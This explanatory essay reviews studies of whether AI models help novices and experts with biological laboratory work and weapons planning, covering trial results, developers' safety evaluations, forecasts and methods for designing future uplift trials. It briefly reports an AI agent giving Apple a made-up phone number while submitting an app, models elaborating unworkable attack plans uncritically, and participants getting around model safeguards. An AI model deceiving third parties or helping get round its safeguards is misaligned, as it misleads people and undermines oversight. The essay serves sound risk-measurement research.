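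| Materials | Supplied, but participants had to choose | Supplied |
| Result | Core tasks completed by 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without | Protein confirmed for 3 of 5 with AI and 2 of 5 without |
| Main obstacle | For cloning, finding a workable approach and then carrying it out | The second day's bench work, where five of six first attempts that failed came to grief |

### Would the models of 2026 do better?

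Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who don't know which details a model needs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices can't judge the advice they get, but they have less need to judge it if it is nearly always right.

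AI advice on the next step in an experiment is still far from that standard. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The agents saw the evidence available at the time and had to say what to do next. The best two of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right one to do next.

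These were decisions in drug discovery and genomics, where even a specialist may hesitate. The criteria depended on what the laboratory had decided, so a different but reasonable choice could score badly. A novice following a standard procedure needs advice that is easier to give. But Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint could show that the models had the relevant knowledge. A novice usually can't supply the kind of hint that an expert gives without thinking. Skeptics have long made a similar point about the difficulty of describing a problem one doesn't understand.

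No randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The recount shows that a flaw in the models partly caused one bottleneck in the 2025 trial, and that this flaw may since have been corrected. Without a new trial, any estimate of how many more novices would now succeed is a guess.

Some engineers have built AI tools to help with the hands-on step itself. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from Stanford and Princeton that films a scientist's hands through smart glasses, compares the video with the written procedure, and warns the wearer about mistakes. After a week of training with it, junior scientists got results in one procedure that Le Cong, the bioengineer who co-leads the project, could not distinguish from those of experts. Cong is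 not a neutral judge, however, and junior scientists are not novices. The article also mentions no comparison group, so the junior scientists might have done nearly as well after a week with an ordinary supervisor.

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) compares two groups of novices, though in the kind of cleanroom chipmakers use rather than a biology lab. Novices with a similar system reached an expert's level on one process within a single session. In the time the expert took, none of those with only the equipment manual finished, and some had not started. Sam Zeloof's first chip took far longer, but he had to choose his processes and repair his machines, while the guided novices carried out a single known process on working equipment. The manual alone is also a poor baseline, since an amateur could watch videos too, and the second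 group's failure to match an expert's speed does not show that they could not do the job.

If the results hold up, they suggest that good coaching can make up for a lot of missing skill when the procedure is known and the equipment is ready. The novices in the Active Site trial had the equipment, but many of those in the AI group who attempted cloning never had the right procedure. Glasses that checked their steps against the wrong procedure would not have helped them.

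## Trials on written tasks and what forecasters expected

In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. On written tasks, models of the same generation made a large difference.

### The first planning studies

The earliest trials, both published in 2024, asked people to make plans rather than answer set questions. RAND had 36 people work in teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models often refused to help, which may have hidden some uplift.

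OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them a research version that refused less. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Novices against experts

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, ran a much longer test in 2025. They used eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with time limits from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English and sociology, did the six sets of written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming and design tasks, each either with AI or without it. Participants working with AI could consult several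 models and compare their answers.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The headline figure of 4.16 is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is larger when the baseline is higher. From a baseline of 20 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy to about 51 percent, whereas multiplying accuracy by 4.16 would raise it to 83 percent.

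On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison shows that novices can outscore experts when they have both AI and more time.

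The one set on which AI did not help was the longest exercise. The novices without AI scored 58 percent and those with it 53 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this exercise, and they suspect that this removed most of the AI group's advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the relevant knowledge quickly. (The staff also left a required instruction out of the participants' version, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

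The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On a set of questions about molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Some novices evidently rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted online in full, so the novices' own contribution may be smaller than it looks.

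In this study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. That would have been poor advice for the cloning task at Active Site, where the models were often wrong. A novice can't easily tell which situation they are in. When participants with AI said they were 100 percent confident, they averaged only about 45 percent. (Those without AI averaged about 35 percent at the same level of confidence.)

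Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models' safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past them. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the figure comes from a search of participants' written comments for complaints, and people don't always mention a refusal that they got around or that affected only one question.

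### Protocols written by experts

AI developers have used written trials to decide how dangerous a new model is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in these trials as notable. Anthropic added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop such weapons.

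Anthropic also ran trials in which biologists with doctorates had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders marked the protocols against a detailed list of requirements, 18 of which were critical, meaning that an error on any one of them would make the whole procedure fail. In the system card describing Claude Opus 4.5's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.668 for people using the model, 1.97 times the average of the internet-only group. The ratio was 1.82 for the earlier Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

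Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but with only ten people in one group and 11 in the other, the trial was too small to distinguish that from 2. The length of the trial also affected the scores. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as in the Opus 4 trial, and the internet-only group did better too. Its average works out at about 0.34, compared with 0.27 in the shorter trial. If Anthropic had reused the internet-only group from the Opus 4 trial, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4, partly because the Opus 4.5 participants had more time.

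Protocols written with Opus 4.5 contained an average of 5.8 critical errors, and one would have been enough to ruin the procedure, so a score of 0.668 does not mean that a protocol was two-thirds of the way to working. The next table gives the averages for five models. Its last column roughly estimates how often a protocol would have no critical errors if all 18 requirements were equally difficult and errors occurred independently.

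| Model used by the biologists | Average critical errors, out of 18 | Calculated chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.57 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.36 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |

The calculation is crude, since a biologist who avoids one error will probably avoid others. But it shows how protocols can improve on average for several model generations while almost none would work. It also suggests that the share that would work could rise quickly once errors become rare. With an average of 1.8 errors, about one protocol in seven would have none.

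Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, by asking biologists to write protocols. Twelve used the model, ten used Opus 4.6 and six used only the internet, and each had 16 hours over three days. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, and its best protocol had two critical errors. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In five attempts on its own, the model averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists who used it.

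Anthropic had meanwhile lowered its warning threshold. For Opus 4.5, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors would have counted as an important signal, but for Mythos Preview the average had to be below 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold. There is a good argument for the change, because a protocol with four fatal errors is useless, and Anthropic had called the old threshold highly conservative and said it might revise it. Still, a reader told only that each model had not met its threshold would not know that the threshold had changed.

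### Plans and teams in 2026

In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts graded the plans and judged that none was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases the model added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

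More than a dozen specialists also tested Mythos Preview. The typical specialist judged that it saved meaningful time, and most could work with it toward a plan with only narrow gaps, though closing them still took outside expertise. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them pointed out that people are also worst at noticing mistakes in unfamiliar subjects, so they may overrate the help they get.

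In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a trial that used teams instead of individuals. Each of the five teams had a biologist, a specialist in operations and an experienced user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps. Another trial compared seven chemists using the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic said the seven benefited significantly, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result a great deal.

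The strongest sign that AI can replace expertise came from a defensive exercise in which six pairs each designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each pair had a biologist and an expert in using AI models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored every pair with one. The work took 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

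The order of the six pairs is weak evidence that nonspecialists do better, because two nonspecialist pairs would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The order is consistent with AI having made up for their lack of knowledge. But nobody attempted the exercise without AI, so the estimate of uplift depends on the graders' guess about how long it would have taken. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, the two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than the three nonspecialist pairs, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which pairs were specialists.

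For the September card, Anthropic also had some of its fellows with scientific and technical backgrounds attempt a harmful design. Graders rated their plans as only marginally feasible. The fellows needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. This finding supports Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubt that novices can judge a model's advice, and it involves a far newer model than those in the Active Site trial.

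Most of these exercises have no comparison group, so they are not trials in the strict sense, but they are informative and matter a great deal to Anthropic's decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, concludes that Anthropic's judgment about chemical and biological risk rests mostly on the model's failures of strategic judgment, original thinking and technical guidance in such exercises. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

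OpenAI has used similar exercises. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic experts who tried to draw dangerous ideas out of GPT-6.2 Astra with simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge might. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI also had the model carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from mistakes. The company has not yet decided what result would be concerning. Neither exercise measures uplift, because neither compares people with AI to people without it.

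### Why the written results look better

The study by Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial both used models available in mid-2025, and few participants in either had any useful experience. Most of the difference in results must therefore come from the tasks.

A model can do a written task by itself. Someone who copies its answer gets its score, so a written trial partly measures the model and only partly measures what a person can do with it. The Nth Country physicists, by contrast, had worked out their paper design themselves. In a laboratory the model's answer is only the beginning, and the novice still has to buy the materials, handle them and repeat the work until it succeeds. (Active Site's participants were spared the buying.)

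Written tasks are also usually independent of each other, so each question starts from a correct description of the situation even if the participant got the previous one wrong. In a real project, an early mistake can ruin the later steps. Trials that ask for a complete protocol partly avoid this problem, but their graders still give credit for the sound parts of a plan that would fail.

A grader who knows the right answer can pass a written list of materials because it includes the right item, even if the novice who submitted it doesn't know which item that is. At the bench the novice has to know, and many of those who attempted Active Site's cloning task did not.

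How much AI helped also depended on how well people did without it. Novices with only the internet got about 5 percent of the written questions right, which left a lot of room for improvement. In Active Site's trial, more than half managed cell culture without AI, which left less room. But this can't be the whole explanation, because few people managed cloning or virus production without AI, and AI didn't produce a large gain on those tasks either.

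Written trials are still useful, because a model that can't help people write a sound protocol is unlikely to help them much with planning a real project. Success in these trials is harder to interpret. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 card that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying it out, and adds in the Mythos Preview card that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, since the laboratory work is difficult for experts.

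### What forecasters expected

People who knew the subject well expected more of the gains on written tasks to carry over to the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

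| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the actual completion rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But they were closer than the superforecasters on the effect of AI. The virologists expected it to raise the completion rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

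The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecasts of how many novices would succeed with AI than against the idea that AI helps. If the true completion rate with AI had been 16 percent, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would have been less than 1 in 200. But the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles a low completion rate.

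Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together, perhaps partly because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

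The small change makes sense if forecasters thought novices' laboratory skills accounted for only part of the risk, and their answers to a hypothetical question suggest that they did. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Given this fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

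A simple calculation shows what that answer implies. Suppose that a share s of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and that the rest stays the same. A fivefold uplift then multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4s. For the risk to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, s must be about one third. The forecasters were also asked about a trial in which half of the novices succeeded, ten times the 5 percent rate, and their median rose to 1.3 percent. That implies a share of about 37 percent, so the two answers are fairly consistent. The other two thirds or so would include laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills. (Medians from a group don't have to follow any one person's reasoning, so this is only a rough interpretation.)

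Most forecasters did not expect anything close to a fivefold uplift soon. After learning the results, they predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. These predictions may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have often improved on written tests faster than forecasters expected, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025.

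## How uplift studies could measure knowledge, materials and time

A repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models would show whether the forecasters were right to expect only 7 percent of novices with AI to finish. It would explain why the others failed only if the researchers also recorded what stopped each of them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to measure uplift in harmful abilities as standard practice. Those measurements should cover bottlenecks as well as completion rates, because a model that removes one bottleneck may not raise the completion rate while another remains.

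Researchers can do this with harmless tasks, such as building a small radio receiver or growing a pure culture of baker's yeast. A beginner can tell immediately whether the radio picks up a station, but may not notice for days that another organism has taken over the yeast. Using both tasks would also test whether novices learn faster when they can see mistakes right away, as Sam Zeloof could with his chips.

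### A measure for each bottleneck

| Bottleneck | What to record | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Whether each piece of advice was right, and whether the person followed it | Give a random half of the participants a plan that experts have checked |
| Tacit knowledge | Success at each hands-on step, and the number and kind of mistakes | Compare people who all have the checked plan |
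| Materials | Hours, days and money spent on getting parts, including wrong orders | Give a random half a complete kit |
| Time and persistence | Hours worked and calendar days to each milestone, and when and why people quit | Follow everyone, including those who quit |

Researchers have to assign the checked plan at random, so that the people who get it are on average no more able than the others. In Active Site's cloning task, the people who ended up with the right approach had found it themselves, so they may also have been better at lab work. If 10 percent of participants finish using their own plan and 40 percent finish using the checked one, a bad plan was stopping about three people in ten. If the figures are 10 and 12 percent, most of the difficulty comes from something other than the plan.

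The same method can distinguish two kinds of AI help. If AI helps only people without the checked plan, it is mainly supplying explicit knowledge. If it also helps people who have the plan, it is probably helping with hands-on skill.

To find out whether users can tell good advice from bad, experts could mark each suggestion in the chat logs right or wrong without knowing which users succeeded. Suppose a model gives 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones. A user who rejects half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones acts on 10 errors but also throws away 40 good suggestions. A user with some judgment might reject 10 of the errors and 5 of the good suggestions. A study that counted only the errors people acted on would score both users the same.

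In their study of written tasks, Zhang and colleagues classified what participants wrote as they worked. One category was for finding and fixing a mistake that would have materially changed the outcome. This category would also be useful in a laboratory, but people can't write down errors they never notice. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using incomplete supplies or mislabeled samples to create problems that would be hard to diagnose without AI. The researchers would know about every planted fault, so they could count the ones people missed. Such faults also occur in real projects, as when the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks changing their technique although the problem was a poor crystal.

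To measure hands-on skill, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site's participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so only a selected group reached the later task. In a yeast study, everyone could start the second stage with a healthy culture. But researchers then can't see how early mistakes build up, so some participants should do the whole project from beginning to end.

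The Active Site and Los Alamos trials both supplied the materials. A radio study could instead give some participants a budget to order their own parts and compare them with people who received a kit. AI might save a beginner several wrong orders, each of which would add a few days of waiting. But the comparison would measure only how well people shop for ordinary parts. It couldn't measure how much harder materials are to get when suppliers check their customers or the law restricts who may buy them.

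Comparing the average time of people who finish can mislead, because AI may also change how many people finish. Suppose that ten people in 100 finish without AI, in 30 days on average. With AI, the same ten would take 25 days, and ten others who would have given up would finish in 45. The average rises to 35 days, so AI seems to have slowed people down even though it helped all 20. It is better to plot the share of all participants who have finished by each day, counting people who quit as not having finished. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues treated people who left as having an unknown finishing time. This estimates how fast they would have been if they had stayed, but it leaves out any effect that AI has on whether people stay.

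### Four groups, two of them with mentors

Most of the amateurs who succeeded had someone to ask. To find out whether AI could take that person's place, researchers could give all participants internet access and randomly assign them to four groups: no further help, AI, a human mentor, or both. The table gives three sets of invented completion rates.

| What is true of AI | Internet | AI | Mentor | AI and mentor |
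|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can replace a mentor | 5% | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| It helps mostly alongside a mentor | 5% | 7% | 25% | 40% |
| It adds little either way | 5% | 6% | 25% | 26% |

A trial with only the first two groups, like Active Site's, would detect the first pattern but could hardly tell the second from the third. The difference matters because AI that mostly helps people with a mentor would do little for someone working alone and in secret, but a lot for a group with one expert. According to Paskov and colleagues, some studies already give their comparison group access to human experts. In the Los Alamos pilot, an expert helped people in both groups when they got stuck, so its groups resembled the last two columns more than the first two.

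The researchers would have to define the mentor's job. The official who answered David Hahn's letters could explain things but never saw the shed, while Carl Willis brought a detector to Aidan McMillan's fusor. For a fair comparison with a chatbot, the mentor should at first answer in writing and see only what the participant sends. A later trial could let the mentor watch in person, to measure how much that helps. The two kinds of help would still differ in other ways, such as the chatbot being available at any hour.

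This design needs a lot of people. To find the second pattern reliably, researchers would have to show that AI helps more with a mentor than without one, which takes about 250 people per group with the table's figures. Showing that AI can replace a mentor also takes large groups, because failing to find a difference between two small groups doesn't show that they are equal. If a mentor's pupils succeed 25 percent of the time, researchers would need about 230 people per group to show that AI is at most 10 percentage points worse. Both group sizes assume an 80 percent chance of getting the right answer. A trial of 1,000 people could therefore test either possibility.

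In practice the study would need more people, because some mentors are better than others. Twenty people who share a mentor provide less information than 20 people with a mentor each. The standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per mentor and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 20 people per mentor and a modest ρ of 0.05, the mentored groups would have to be almost twice as large.

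### Whom to recruit

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, whereas Richard Hull was unpaid when he spent a winter on a neutron detector. Paid students may quit sooner than people who chose the project themselves, and they may use AI differently. Romero-Severson and colleagues think pay could imitate some of an attacker's motivation, but warn that it could attract people who mainly want the money. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks, points out that participants might break the rules to earn larger bonuses, for instance by using a chatbot at home. In Active Site's internet group, four of the 76 people admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

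Researchers could find persistent people by setting an unpaid qualifying task that takes a couple of weeks and assigning only those who finish it to the groups. The results would then apply to people who don't give up easily, who resemble Hull or Anders Behring Breivik more than a student with a free summer does. Researchers should report how many people dropped out of the qualifying task, so that readers know how unusual the remaining participants are.

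However, hobbyists who have built things with a chatbot for two years may refuse to join a group without AI. In an update on its experiments, METR (2026) reports that more and more software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* quotes METR's finding that 30 to 50 percent of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will underestimate the gain.

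*Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people using the current model with people using the next one. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that such a test could cost about $10,000 per model for 50 software tasks of about an hour each. Laboratory work would cost far more. Measuring only the change from one model to the next also hides the total change, which is the "boiling frog" problem. The same post suggests comparing skilled and unskilled people who all have AI. This would help misuse research because, if novices with AI did as well as trained people with AI, a lack of training would no longer be much of an obstacle.

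Real attackers won't volunteer, so every study uses substitutes. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Another warned that people new to AI might show little uplift now and much more after six months of practice. Researchers can test participants' skill with AI beforehand and spread the skilled users evenly across the groups, which also lets them measure how much that skill matters with little extra work.

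### Trained people or novices first?

Researchers have good reason to study people with some training before they study complete novices. Those with training know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model sooner than novices will. A model may have been helping second-year biology students for a year or more by the time novices start to succeed, so a developer that waits for uplift among novices could get its warning late.

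The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, in a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs. About 300 people without a biology PhD would want to cause mass harm, compared with an average of 0.2 people who have one. An expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This example makes training look rarer than it is, because many people without doctorates have useful skills. American institutions award about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science a year, or about 1.3 million in ten years. If those graduates are counted as the trained group, the ratio falls to roughly 230.

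The number of people AI could help matters for estimating how large the risk could become, but a developer deciding when to add safeguards needs the earliest reliable sign of uplift, which is more likely to come from people with some training. Studies of trained people can also be smaller, because researchers can give each participant two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. This works less well for novices, who learn so much from the first task that the two results are hard to compare.

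*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomized study in which five skilled people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers. They worked faster with AI and recovered better when they got stuck. The gain was statistically significant even with so few participants, but the study can't show who else would benefit. Luca Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and original research has no known answers to grade against.

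### How many people a trial needs

Let p₀ be the completion rate without AI, p₁ the rate with it, and p̄ the average of the two. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 percent test, which gives a false positive one time in 20 if AI makes no difference, and the 0.84 comes from setting power at 80 percent.

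| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |

The largest laboratory trial so far, Active Site's, had about 76 people per group. If the baseline success rate is 5 percent, a trial of that size can reliably detect a fourfold gain but not a doubling. Detecting a doubling would take 435 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter significance threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims, which would raise that number to about 740. Half of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants or fewer.

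Active Site's planning shows how a trial can end up too small. Based on pilot simulations, its researchers assumed that the internet group's success rates would be 53 percent for cell culture, 58.5 percent for cloning and 42 percent for virus production. The actual rates were 55, 18 and 12 percent. A larger pilot would have cost little compared with the trial itself.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that statistical power is worth pursuing, because people differ so much and the outcomes are so hard to measure. They prefer detailed observations of how people use AI. Their rule of thumb for group size is one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, or about 100 people if that chance is 1 percent. This is hard to justify, because the chance of giving up is not the chance that AI makes the difference. Even if AI did make the difference for 1 percent of people, a group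 of 100 would have only a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 95 percent chance would require about 300 people. Their case for observation is stronger, because they saw while watching volunteers, before they had finished designing their study, that one version of ChatGPT described red buttons that did not exist. But a developer that has to decide whether uplift is 1.2-fold or threefold also needs numbers.

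### What milestones can and can't show

More people reach an intermediate milestone than finish, so a doubling is much easier to detect there. Detecting a rise from 30 to 60 percent takes 42 people per group, about a tenth of the number needed to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent. This advantage depends on AI producing a larger gain in percentage points at the milestone than at completion. If AI adds only 5 points at the milestone, as in the last row of the table, the effect is harder to detect there.

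Suppose that without AI, 30 people in 100 reach a milestone and five of them finish, and that with AI, 60 reach it. If the extra 30 are as able as the others, ten people will now finish. But if AI only helped people who can't do the last step reach the milestone, five will finish, as before. Sixty people reach the milestone in both cases, so that number alone doesn't show whether more will finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly acknowledges that smaller steps reveal differences more clearly but are a less direct measure of whether people can finish the whole sequence.

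The position of a milestone also matters. Hong and colleagues placed theirs late in each task, so the milestones could not distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had made none. For this reason, they later divided the tasks into smaller steps. Researchers should choose the steps before they see the results, because with 20 steps to pick from, they can usually find one on which AI did well.

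### Trials that keep up with the models

Large trials are slow. In reflections for METR, Righetti notes that four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, and that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes running a trial roughly every six months alongside model releases, rather than one for every model, to check whether developers' quick tests of each new model still predict what people can do with it. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest running one or more large experiments to find out exactly where AI helps, then turning those moments into video, text and audio problems for later models.

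Righetti's plan depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial reveals unexpected uplift from a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do so once anyone can download the model, so for open models the evidence would have to come before release. Even for closed models, he urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good ones take months to develop.

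Righetti regards a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, as a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. At the trial's rate of roughly $12,400 per participant, a trial with 870 people would cost about $10.8 million. The true figure should be lower because, according to Righetti, most of the costs are fixed. He adds that giving participants another model is easy once they are there. But if everyone uses several models, researchers can't tell which one helped, and separating the models' effects requires a full-sized group for each.

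A six-month schedule also looks ambitious, since the first trial took four people more than a year, though a second should be quicker. The trials would have to use the same tasks and similar recruits each time for their results to be comparable. They would also need fixed versions of the models. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, even though its name hadn't changed.

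The easiest of Righetti's lessons to apply is to collect predictions in advance. Because forecasters had written down their expectations, they could not claim later that they had always expected little uplift. Future researchers could also ask forecasters which bottleneck will stop most people.

### Learning from single projects

Large trials can't cover projects that take one person a year. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn from long, messy, real-world tasks that someone may attempt only once. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give one such task to an AI agent (a model that can act on its own), let people help with incidental obstacles, and study in detail what happened instead of computing a score.

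In Kapoor and colleagues' first test, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded after five human interventions, only one of which they blame on the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. The logs showed that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number, which the result alone would not have revealed.

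Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers state what ability they are testing, record every human intervention, analyze and publish the logs, monitor the work as it happens, do practice runs first, and report the cost. Companies don't always meet these standards. Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They do credit Google for reporting the cost to the cent.

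These rules are for tests of agents but would suit amateurs who build with AI almost as well. If Hudhayfa Nazoordeen had kept a log of his questions, the advice people gave him and the hours he spent on each leak, his fusor would be far better evidence. A hobby forum could ask for such a log along with the neutron data. Kapoor and colleagues plan to include physical tasks in later tests, which could make the results easier to compare with amateur projects.

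Researchers can't calculate a success rate from one success, however well it is recorded. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, saying their method shows what an agent can do under good conditions, not how often it would succeed. They value it mainly as an early warning. They would also like researchers to report successes per attempt or per dollar where possible. For amateurs, that would mean recording the projects people abandon.

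### Harmless stand-ins

Nobody should give novices a dangerous task to find out whether they can do it. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that even a participant's likely mistakes must not create anything hazardous. Active Site used low-risk materials, and an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work.

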